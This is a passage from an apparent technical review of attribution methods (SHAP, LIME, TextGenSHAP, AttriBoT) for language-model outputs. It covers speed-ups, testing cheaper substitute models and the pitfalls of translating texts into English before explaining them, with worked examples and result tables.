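$$\phi_i(y)=\mathbb E_S\bigl[\max\{p(y\mid S\cup\{i\})-p(y\mid S),\,0\}\bigr]$$

S contains the parts revealed before i, and p is 1 for the answer the model writes and 0 for all others. Enouen and colleagues take this formulation from the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voters' power.

The formula ignores decreases, so its values lack the additivity of ordinary Shapley values. Suppose the answer changes to "Rontgen", then to "Curie", then back to "Rontgen" as more passages are added. The formula credits "Rontgen" twice, whereas ordinary Shapley values would count +1, −1 and +1, for a total of 1.

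The method also treats "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie" as different answers. This is tolerable for answers of a few words, but the wording of a 200-token summary would change with almost every new passage, so the counts would be spread over hundreds of texts that each occur once. TextGenSHAP is therefore a poor fit for summaries and most chatbot replies.

### From hours to minutes

TextGenSHAP's largest saving in computation comes from scoring text hierarchically. It first scores whole passages, then examines sentences and words only in passages that reach a threshold, set at 10 or 30 percent in the experiments. The resulting scores are a form of Owen value.

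Suppose there are ten passages of 100 words each. With 100 orders, scoring every word directly takes 100,000 runs, while scoring the passages takes 1,000. If only one passage reaches the threshold, its 100 words and the nine other passages make 109 parts, which take another 10,900 runs. The total is 11,900 runs, 88 percent fewer than scoring every word directly, partly because words in the other nine passages get no scores of their own.

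The second speed-up is speculative decoding, which means guessing an answer and checking the guess in one pass. Altered copies of a prompt often produce the same few answers, so TextGenSHAP stores every answer it has seen in a tree, where "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie" share the branch "Marie". For each new prompt, one pass through the decoder checks the whole tree, with each token attending only to earlier tokens on its own branch. If the tree contains the answer the model would write, no further passes are necessary. Otherwise, the model writes the answer normally and TextGenSHAP adds it to the tree, so using the tree doesn't change the answers.

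Enouen and colleagues timed these steps on one Nvidia A100 graphics card with 40 GB of memory. Each input had ten retrieved passages, and they sampled 100 orders. The ranges cover different thresholds:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | With hierarchy | With hierarchy and stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes to 2.3 hours | 10 to 35 minutes |
| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 2.0 to 4.8 hours | 1.1 to 4.2 hours |

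The advertised reduction from hours to minutes holds for T5-large, but T5-XXL, which has about 11 billion parameters, still takes more than an hour. With ten orders instead of 100, Enouen and colleagues report a reduction from about two hours to five minutes.

Fewer orders may be enough for some purposes. Enouen and colleagues also used the passage scores to rerank search results and measured how well the top results covered the passages containing the answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, this recall score rose from 84.2 for the original ranking to 86.0 with three orders, 87.5 with ten and 88.5 with 100. But reranking by attention weights, which requires no altered prompts, reached 88.4. These scores measure search quality. The researchers did little to compare TextGenSHAP with other explanation methods such as LIME, which they considered infeasible at this scale.

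Other speed-ups change how attention is computed. Flash Attention computes standard attention in blocks, so memory use grows linearly with input length instead of quadratically. In the first version of their paper, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) used it to process up to 20,000 tokens on a single GPU. Block-sparse attention skips the connections between separate blocks of text.

The third works only with T5-FiD, whose encoder reads each passage separately. TextGenSHAP encodes all the passages once and then hides some of them from the decoder. Scoring whole passages took 5.25 minutes without this step or speculative decoding, and 8.5 seconds when the program reused the encoded passages and generated 100 answers at a time.

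### Which speed-ups work for decoder-only models

All three models are encoder-decoders, and Palikhe and colleagues list TextGenSHAP under that architecture in their survey. The timings don't transfer to decoder-only models, but several of the techniques should:

| Speed-up | Suitable for decoder-only models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | yes | it changes only which prompts the model runs |
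| Tree of stored answers | yes, with access to the model and short answers | answer tokens attend only to earlier tokens in both architectures |
| Flash Attention | yes | it computes the same attention with less memory |
| Block-sparse attention | usually not | it changes the output of a model trained with full attention |
| Encoding each passage once | no | later passages absorb information from earlier ones |

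In the last case, if the explainer blocks only the answer's attention to passage 1, information from passage 1 can still reach the answer through passage 2.

One-way attention also has an advantage because a program can store the model's internal results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for any other prompt that begins the same way. This store is called a key-value cache. According to *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), the beginnings must match token for token, and the cache for about 3,800 tokens takes up 557 megabytes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

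Leave-one-out benefits directly because an explainer that removes the eighth of ten sentences can reuse the computation for the first seven. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) calculate that this halves the work in theory, and they measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

Random subsets gain much less from reuse. If each part has a 50% chance of being removed, on average only one part is kept before the first removal. An exact calculation over ten sentences can do better by running subsets with the same beginning together. Reuse then reduces the number of document sentences the model processes across the 1,024 prompts from 5,120 to 1,023. The model must still process any text after the document, such as the question and answer, for each prompt.

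Some newer systems can also reuse the cache for text that follows a removed passage. According to *DARIC*, they commonly recompute part of the cache to fit the new context. Any remaining error would affect the attributions, and a user couldn't tell it apart from the effect of removing the passage.

AttriBoT combines caching, hierarchical scoring and smaller models, which together can make attribution more than 300 times faster. Its main target was Llama 3.1 70B, so it provides the evidence on decoder-only models that TextGenSHAP lacks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. This result supports scoring paragraphs first, but it doesn't cover Shapley values, because AttriBoT approximates only leave-one-out scores.

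### Testing a smaller model before using it

The ACL 2026 method from Liu, Yu and colleagues first tests a small open model on the task. It then computes LIME or KernelSHAP explanations on that model and uses them to explain an expensive one.

The test uses the linear function that LIME and KernelSHAP fit, which can predict the answer to any altered copy of the input. Fidelity, as Liu and colleagues measure it, is the share of altered copies for which the prediction matches the expensive model's actual answer. The test then proceeds as follows:

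1. Choose an input to which both models give the same answer.
2. Explain it with each model and measure how well both explanations predict the expensive model's answers.
3. Calculate the difference d = q_small − 0.9 q_large, where q is the fidelity of each model's explanation.
4. Repeat with more inputs. After each one, calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference.
5. Accept the small model if the whole interval is above zero and reject it if the whole interval is below zero. If neither has happened after 50 inputs, reject it.

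The interval after n inputs is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the expensive model's own explanations have a fidelity of 0.90 and the small model's have 0.85. The average difference is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04. With ten inputs and a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.076, so the small model passes.

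After that, each new input only requires comparing the two models' answers. If they match, the user gets the small model's explanation. Otherwise, the explainer runs on the large model.

Testing 50 inputs with 1,000 altered copies each takes about 50,000 calls to the expensive model. Liu and colleagues put the cost at more than $100 for GPT-4o. The method therefore saves money only for someone who needs many explanations of the same task.

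### Savings and fidelity

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024. The expensive ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 70B and the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. The small ones were Llama 3.1 8B and the four Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on 2,210 film-review sentences, 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions in five subjects, and 200 factual questions with short free-text answers. They scored free text by the similarity between embeddings.

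The table shows the results for LIME explanations of GPT-4o. The savings are for the best small model that passed the test. For the exam questions, the fidelity figure for Qwen 2.5 7B's explanations includes only questions where both models gave the same answer.

| Task | Saving, small model free | Saving, small model at API prices | Fidelity, GPT-4o's explanations | Fidelity, Qwen 2.5 7B's explanations |
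|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 92.9% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| Exam questions | 82.2% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Factual questions | 96.1% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 89.4% |

The paper's headline saving of 90.5 percent is the average for GPT-4o over both explanation methods, calculated as if the small model were free. With the small model charged at API prices, the average is about 87 percent. The savings are smaller when the target model is cheaper. For LIME explanations of GPT-4o mini, the savings at API prices were 68 percent on the film reviews and 65 percent on the exam questions.

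The claim of "over 90% fidelity" is also relative to the score of GPT-4o's own explanations. On the exam questions, 80.8 percent is about 92 percent of the 88.0 percent that those explanations achieved.

The 96.1 percent saving on the 200 factual questions looks too high. It means that the test and handling all the disagreements together cost as much as explaining about eight questions with GPT-4o, so the small model's answers must have counted as the same as GPT-4o's on at least 96 percent of the questions. That is hard to believe for open factual questions. The rule that the two outputs must be equal also has no obvious meaning for free text. If the program compared similarity scores, and each score compared a model's answer with that model's own original answer, both scores would be 1 on every unaltered question and the check would never reject anything. The evidence that the answer check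 works comes from the other two tasks.

### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can agree on an answer while relying on different words, and an explanation of one would then mislead a user about the other. The exam results show how often this matters. The table gives the fidelity of LIME explanations when they predict GPT-4o's answers to altered exam questions, first for all questions and then only for those to which both models gave the same answer:

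| Explanations from | Chemistry, all | Chemistry, same answer | Microeconomics, all | Microeconomics, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.5% | 69.4% | 52.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.9% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.6% | 73.4% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | | 89.7% | |

Requiring the same answer helps a great deal but doesn't eliminate the gap in fidelity. In microeconomics, a small model needs a fidelity of about 80.8 percent to reach nine tenths of GPT-4o's own, and only Qwen 2.5 7B reaches it. The test would therefore detect that the other three are poor substitutes, even though it uses only questions on which they agree with GPT-4o.

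The test can still miss large differences. Suppose GPT-4o changes its answer about a long review only when four particular words are all missing, and the small model changes its answer only when four different words are all missing. Each altered copy keeps every word with a probability of one half, and all copies have equal weight. A linear fit to GPT-4o gives each of its four words a coefficient of 1/8, and a fit to the small model does the same for the other four. Neither function falls below 11/16, so both predict "no change" for every copy. GPT-4o keeps its answer in 15 of 16 copies, so both explanations have a fidelity of 94 percent. The small model passes the test easily, although the two explanations share no important words.

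The test measures how well an explanation predicts answers, so it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions. This is most likely to matter for long or repetitive texts, where removing words rarely changes the answer.

Another weakness is that the test averages over inputs, so a small model can pass even if its explanations are poor for some of them. The answer check won't catch those inputs if the two models give the same answer. Calculating a new interval after every input also gives a borderline model up to 49 chances to pass, so the real risk of a wrong acceptance is higher than the 95 percent level implies. This did little harm in the experiments, where on average 98.9 percent of the accepted models met the threshold, and the few that didn't still averaged over 89 percent of the expensive model's fidelity.

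### Better evidence for a substitute

Comparing the attributions directly would expose the example with the four words. AttriBoT compared the attributions of Llama 3.1 70B with those of smaller Llama models. The smaller models used teacher forcing to score the large model's answer, rather than their own, with and without each sentence. The correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

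These models are closely related, so the result may not hold for a small Llama and a GPT model. A few very influential sentences can also produce a high correlation even if the models disagree about the rest. This approach needs only the text of the answer, so users can apply it even when a company returns no probabilities, but then they can't check the correlation.

A safer version uses the small model only to decide what to leave out. AttriBoT can drop the passages that seem unimportant and then score the rest with the large model, so the final scores come from the model being explained. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten pieces of text, these included 85 percent of the pieces that the large model scored exceptionally high. The other 15 percent were dropped in the first step, so they would not receive a final score.

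Another way to check a small model's explanations is to act on them and measure the effect on the expensive model. Liu and colleagues removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts for as long as it retained 90 percent of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random removal eliminated 46 percent of the examples, removal guided by Qwen's explanations 55 percent, and removal guided by GPT-4o's own explanations 60 percent. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen's explanations achieved 91.3 percent of the performance of GPT-4o's, but random removal already achieved about three quarters. Qwen's explanations gave about two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's gave.

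The results were better for finding harmful examples that the researchers had added to the prompts. When they removed the examples that Qwen's explanations identified, GPT-4o's accuracy on film-review sentences was 94.0 percent, compared with 94.2 percent when they used GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1 percent when they removed examples at random. Small models may therefore be good enough to find a few damaging examples, even if their detailed rankings differ from those of a larger model.

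Liu and colleagues expect substitutes to work less well on problems that require extreme reasoning. Their exam results suggest this too, with lower fidelity in chemistry and computer science than in the three social-science subjects. Models that reason at length before answering would need new tests. If the substitute disagreed with the expensive model more often, more explanations would have to come from the expensive model, and the savings would be smaller.

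### Using an encoder as the substitute

A user could also explain a chatbot's sentiment labels by running SHAP on a BERT classifier that usually gives the same labels. This takes little compute and avoids all the difficulties of generated text, but the results explain only BERT unless a test shows that they also hold for the chatbot. Agreement on the labels is weak evidence that the two models rely on the same words. If there are two possible labels and each model is right on 95 percent of reviews, they must agree on at least 90 percent, whichever words they use.

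The test from Liu and colleagues uses only a model's outputs on altered inputs, so it could also be applied to an encoder. To pass, BERT would have to predict how the chatbot's label changes when words are removed, which is much harder than matching the chatbot's labels on complete reviews. Even an encoder that passes can't show how the chatbot's instructions affected the label, because its input doesn't include them.

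## Translating texts into English before explaining them

An English BERT classifier can replace a chatbot only on English texts, so someone who works with Turkish or Hindi messages would have to translate them first. Other users might translate the text but keep the decoder-only model, hoping for an explanation that is easier to compute or read. Apparently no one has published a test of how translation affects SHAP or LIME explanations of a decoder-only model, but worked examples and experiments on related questions show many of the problems it can cause.

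### Which prediction the explanation describes

Let x be the original text, T(x) its English translation and f the model's score. Translation can enter the explanation in three ways:

| What the user does | Text the model receives | Prediction explained | Words that get attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| explains the translation | T(x) | f(T(x)) | English |
| explains the translation, but scores the source words | T(x) | f(T(x)) | original |
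| explains the original and translates only the labels in the plot | x | f(x) | original, with English labels |

The simplest option is to explain the translation. The user translates the text once and then treats it like any other English text. The attributions add up to f(T(x)), the model's score for the translation, minus its score for the fully masked translation. The calculation doesn't use f(x), the model's score for the original text.

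A user can score the source words through word alignment, in which a program matches corresponding words in the two texts. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used alignment to carry scores from other languages into English. They added up the scores of all the words matched to each English word, so the English "8pm" gets the combined score of the German "20" and "Uhr". The same addition works from English into other languages.

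The alternative is to mask words in the original, translate each altered copy and run the model on the translation. The value function is then v(S) = f(T(x_S)), where x_S is the original with only the words in S visible. This explains the translator and the model together, so an insult that the translator drops gets a score near zero. But every altered copy needs its own translation, and the translator may add words to turn a fragment into a fluent sentence.

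Translating only the labels changes neither the input nor the attributions. It is the only procedure in the table that explains the model's output for the original text.

If the deployed system already translates its inputs, f(T(x)) is the right prediction to explain. There can be good reasons to translate. *Comparison of commercial decoder only large language models* puts the share of English in the training data of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at about 90 percent, and leaves open whether these models judge sentiment better in the original language or in translation. If translation improves accuracy, the developer should add it to the system and then explain the new system, since an explanation based on translated inputs would otherwise describe a system that nobody uses.

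### A negation without a word of its own

The Turkish word "beğenmedim" means "I did not like it". The stem "beğen" means "like", "-me" negates it, "-di" marks the past and "-m" means "I". Suppose SHAP gives the English translation these invented attributions for the log-odds of "positive":

| I | did | not | like | it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −2.4 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The most important English word is "not", but the Turkish text has no separate word to receive its score. If the alignment program links all five English words to "beğenmedim", the Turkish word gets −1.5, which only repeats the total. If it links only "like" to "beğenmedim", the Turkish word gets +1.0, the other −2.5 is lost, and the plot shows a complaint as praise.

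The English result also depends on the translator. "I disliked it" is an equally good translation that doesn't contain "not", so a finding that the model relies on "not" partly reflects the translator's choice of words.

Explaining the Turkish text directly doesn't separate the negation either, because "beğenmedim" is a single feature. But a Turkish speaker can test the negation's effect by replacing the word with "beğendim" ("I liked it") and comparing the model's two scores. This takes one more run, keeps the text grammatical and also works in longer reviews.

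### When the translation changes the prediction

Suppose a Spanish post contains the insult "pendejo", which the translator renders as "fool". The model's log-odds of "offensive" are f(x) = 1.2 for the original, a probability of 0.77, and f(T(x)) = −0.4 for the translation, a probability of 0.40. If the fully masked text scores 0 in both languages, the attributions for the translation add up to −0.4. They are arithmetically correct, but they explain why the model classified the translation as inoffensive, not why it classified the original post as offensive.

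Rescaling the attributions can't fix this, because reaching a total of 1.2 would mean multiplying each one by −3, which would turn every word that supports "offensive" into one that opposes it.

The scores are invented, but the translation comes from *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), which gives "pendejo" translated as "fool" as an example of how Google Translate softened insults. Ambiguous translations contributed to about 20 percent of the study's 126 misclassified Spanish tweets, or roughly 25.

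An accurate translation can still differ from text originally written in English. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to distinguish translated English from original English, with no machine translations in its training data. It still identified machine-translated texts as translations with 90 percent accuracy. A language model could respond to the same differences, and an explanation of T(x) would then include their effect.

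Translation can also remove information that the model uses, such as the language of the text. *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning* (2024) describes classifiers trained on data in which some labels were more common in one language than in another. SHAP values showed that the model had picked up this imbalance even in uninformative tokens, so it classified texts partly by their language. If a moderation model is stricter with posts because they are in Turkish, an explanation of their English translations can't reveal this, and an audit for discrimination could miss it.

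Zaman and Belinkov measured how similar attributions are across translations. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, on English data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the attributions for English texts with those for the Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French versions, using word alignment. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that corresponding words always have the same order of importance:

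| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.04 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input, averaged with its sign | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input, size only | 0.72 |

Zaman and Belinkov interpret a low correlation as a sign that the explanation method is unfaithful, because a multilingual model should rely on corresponding words in each language. A low correlation could also mean that the model relies on different words in each language, and random sampling alone would lower the correlations for LIME and Shapley values. The methods in the last two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the numbers for each word, so keeping the sign, as LIME and Shapley values do, seems to make agreement much harder.

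Whatever the main cause, the results don't support treating a LIME explanation of a translation as an explanation of the original. Attributions also agreed less for languages in which the models were less accurate, which are the languages users have most reason to translate. Current decoder-only models may be more consistent than these encoders from 2019 and 2020, but that needs testing.

### Do the usual reasons hold?

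The most obvious reason to translate is that the reader doesn't know the original language. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-support and public-service systems in which people write in Hindi or Malay but the analysts need English. Translating the plot's labels meets that need without changing what the model receives. The translations need some care. For example, "beğenmedim" should appear as "did not like", not "like". A full translation beside the plot would help the reader follow the context.

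Another option is to ask the model for an explanation in English. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on inference, fact-checking and hate-speech detection, using inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali. The models had to quote evidence from the input and add an explanation, either in the input's language or in English. The researchers then masked the quoted evidence and counted how often the predicted label changed.

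The label changed less often with English explanations in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. For Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, the share of changed labels fell from 57.9 to 10.1 percent, although accuracy stayed almost the same. The quoted evidence therefore seems to have mattered less to the prediction.

The other half of the test complicates this conclusion, because when the model saw only the quoted evidence, it kept its label more often with English explanations, again in all 24 combinations. On Hindi fact-checking, the share of labels kept rose from 33.4 to 61.2 percent. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the two results together as a sign of neat justifications written after the fact. But by their own definitions, the English explanations got worse on one measure of faithfulness and better on the other. The experiment also concerns explanations that the models wrote themselves,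 whereas SHAP values don't depend on the language in which somebody later describes them.

A more technical reason is that tokenizers often split words from other languages into many pieces, which makes a plot hard to read. English words split too. *Evaluating SHAP Explanations for Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, a student project, gives "Mathematicians" as an example:

| "Math" | "ema" | "tician" | "s" | Whole word |
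|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.0097 | +0.0016 | +0.0026 | +0.0026 | +0.0164 |

Adding up the values of a word's pieces makes the explanation readable and preserves the total. The sum can differ from the value the word would get as a single feature, as happened with "New York" in the earlier example of Owen values. Treating each word as one feature from the start avoids this difference and saves computation. For a 16-word sentence that splits into 32 tokens, this cuts the number of model runs for full Owen values by about three quarters.

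SHAP and LIME can also explain text in languages other than English, though some users may assume otherwise. Both tools need a way to divide the text and a score for each altered copy, and neither requirement depends on English. LIME's standard software divides text at spaces and punctuation, which fails for Chinese or Thai, but users can supply their own function to divide the text. In *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) found that researchers often apply LIME and similar methods to other languages without modification. They complain that the field has developed few methods designed for multilingual models, and that work on languages with few resources is especially simplistic.

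The extra components of newer methods depend more on the language of the text. MExGen needs a grammatical parser to find phrases, and its entailment score needs a model that works in the language of the answers. Mihaila and colleagues warn that LIME-LLM's altered sentences may vary in quality between languages. If only the entailment model is limited to English, the user can translate the generated answers instead of the prompts. The model being explained then receives the original text, and translation errors affect only the comparison of answers.

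Translating a text into English does not make the SHAP library support more decoder-only models. As Wei and colleagues note, the library already extends to generative models. Whether it recognises a particular model depends on the model's class, so an unrecognised model will cause the same error with an English prompt as with a Turkish one. Translation also does not change whether the model has a mask token or whether a company's interface returns probabilities.

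Translation can let the user apply a different model, such as an English sentiment classifier, but this replaces both the text and the model.

### Right-to-left scripts in SHAP and LIME plots

Users of Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Hebrew have had a concrete reason to prefer English, because SHAP and LIME plots often made their words unreadable. The attributions were correct, but Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the plots, put letters in the wrong order and failed to join those that should connect. Zia and Malik wrote a package called SHAP-RTL that draws the labels properly and leaves the attributions unchanged.

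To measure the problem, they took 200 words per language from explanations of hate-speech and offensive-language classifiers. They drew each word as a plot label, had a text-recognition program read it back and counted the wrong characters. An error rate of 0 means perfect recovery, and a rate near 1 means that almost nothing was recoverable. They compared the default labels with a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting:

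| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8, default | 3.10.8, workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0, default | 3.11.0, workaround | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mainly from the recognition program, which also struggled with larger, correctly drawn words in those languages.

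Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixes most of the problem by itself. But it breaks the workaround that many users had adopted, because it reorders text that the workaround has already reordered. A plot that was readable before the upgrade can become unreadable without any error message. The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it substitutes special characters that the usual Urdu font doesn't contain.

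SHAP-RTL has little advantage in this test for users of the new version. But the test supplied a suitable font for every language. Unlike Matplotlib, SHAP-RTL chooses one automatically, which matters most for Urdu. SHAP-RTL's labels are images, so readers can't search them and screen readers can't read them. The plots also still run from left to right.

Zia and Malik used simple word-count classifiers, so every feature was a word or a pair of words. With a language model, the user would first have to combine the token scores into word scores, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no correct form of its own. SHAP-RTL can also redraw the same plot with English labels. The plot still explains f(x) and only its display is translated, so users don't need to translate the input just to get a readable plot.

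### Sentiment explanations in four languages

Two other studies from 2026 explained predictions in the original languages. In *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues collected between 1,498 and 1,879 texts in each of English, German, Hausa and Amharic. One trained annotator per language recorded each text's overall sentiment and marked the words that expressed it. The researchers fine-tuned six encoders and explained their predictions with Captum's integrated gradients rather than SHAP or LIME. They added up the scores of each word's pieces and counted the word as positive or negative according to the total.

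They also prompted decoder-only models to label the sentiment and tag the words that expressed it. The table shows agreement with the annotators as an F1 score, which combines the share of marked words that the method found with the share of its choices that were right:

| Method | Amharic | English | German | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, best of six encoders | 23.3 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 16.6 |
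| GPT-4.1-mini, tagging words after three examples | 43.9 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 37.1 |

English had the lowest agreement for all six encoders, so this result gives no reason to expect that translating into English would make attributions look more sensible. It doesn't show that English is harder to explain, because the English posts were mostly about opposition to vaccines and had a different annotator.

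The encoder scores are hard to interpret. The best agreement score for Amharic, 23, came from a German version of BERT. When the researchers trained that model to tag Amharic sentiment words directly, its F1 score was at most 1.1, so it probably reached 23 with almost no ability to interpret the text. The rule for converting scores into labels probably lowered agreement, because a cut-off at zero marks nearly every word as positive or negative, while the annotators marked only some.

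GPT-4.1-mini did well at finding words that people associate with sentiment, but Yimam and colleagues didn't test whether its own sentiment labels depended on those words.

### LIME for hate speech in Hindi and Telugu

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) applies LIME to encoders that classify hate speech. Three annotators per language marked the hateful words in 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. Translation can lose the hateful sense of an expression. One Hindi post says, roughly, that whoever feels offended may comment and that dogs are allowed to bark. The annotators marked the Hindi expression for feeling offended as hateful, but its English translation looks harmless.

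The researchers fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and MuRIL, and compared LIME with a method of their own. They also prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral's large model from July 2024 to classify the posts and list the hateful words. The faithfulness tests used each explanation's top five words. These are the results for XLM-R with LIME and for Llama:

| Language | Method | Accuracy | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
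|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | XLM-R with LIME | 0.793 | 0.514 | 0.647 | 0.309 |
| Telugu | Llama 3.1, prompted | 0.636 | 0.515 | not computed | not computed |
| Hindi | XLM-R with LIME | 0.854 | 0.307 | 0.665 | 0.730 |
| Hindi | Llama 3.1, prompted | 0.517 | 0.426 | not computed | not computed |
| English | XLM-R with LIME | 0.822 | 0.389 | 0.650 | 0.124 |
| English | Llama 3.1, prompted | 0.756 | 0.400 | not computed | not computed |

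LIME ran on all three languages without translation, but the quality of its explanations varied. In Hindi, removing the five words LIME ranked highest usually undid the prediction, yet those words alone did little to support it. In English, the top five words were nearly enough to support the prediction on their own. The Telugu figures are less informative because the average post has only 6.5 words, so the top five make up most of it.

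Llama's word lists for Hindi matched the annotators better than LIME's did, although it classified only 52 percent of the posts correctly.

Rehman and colleagues left the faithfulness columns empty for the prompted models because prompting gave them labels without probabilities. This was a limit of their setup more than of decoder-only models, since Llama 3.1 has open weights and they could have compared the probabilities of two label tokens. Even without probabilities, they could have counted how often masking the listed words changed the label, as Banerjee and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen.

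The Telugu posts were originally written in Latin letters, and the researchers converted them to Telugu script before giving them to any model. They suspect that errors in this conversion contributed to the prompted models' poor accuracy in Telugu. Like translation, the conversion changed the text before it reached the models, so the explanations apply to the converted posts.

The new method in *X-MuTeST* compares the score of the whole post with the scores of fragments of one to three words. Its faithfulness scores were better than LIME's on the ordinary XLM-R in all three languages, but slightly worse on the ordinary MuRIL in Hindi. The published formula is puzzling because it gives a word more importance the further its fragments' scores are from the whole post's score, so an insult that is enough by itself for a label of "hate" would get little importance. The software may instead remove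 the fragments from the post, which would make more sense.

### Checks for a translated explanation

Users who still want to explain a translation can first check whether the model gives the original text x and its translation T(x) the same label. This takes one extra run per text, compared with hundreds for the explanation. If the labels agree on 90 percent of texts, one in ten explanations of the translations describes a label that the model didn't give to the original. For those texts, the user should explain the original.

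The difference between the scores is more informative. In the Spanish example, it is −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6. If the most important English word has an attribution of 0.5, translating the post changed the score more than three times as much as that word did. A small difference is reassuring but not conclusive, since the effects of a softened insult and an added negative phrase could cancel out. Deleting the same clause from both texts is a stronger test. If this lowers the score by 0.9 in Turkish and by 0.1 in English, the English explanation doesn't describe how the model treated that clause in the original.

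Translating a text several times shows how much the score depends on the choice of words. Suppose three translations of a review get scores of −1.0, −0.7 and −1.3. Their standard deviation is 0.3, so an attribution of 0.1 is too small to interpret. The user should compare the explanations by meaning, since "did not like" in one translation may correspond to "disliked" in another. Even if the translations agree, the comparison with f(x) is still necessary, because every translator might soften the same insult. A bilingual reader can catch such errors. Banerjee and colleagues had two bilingual annotators per language check 50 texts from their translated test data for changes of meaning and for labels that no longer applied.

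These checks work best for classification. If a decoder-only model answers freely, it may answer a Turkish prompt in Turkish and an English prompt in English. The log-probabilities of the two answers aren't comparable, because the answers consist of different tokens. The user could translate one answer and compare the meanings, but that translation may introduce another error. If the task allows it, the user can ask for the same one-token label in both prompts and compare its scores directly.
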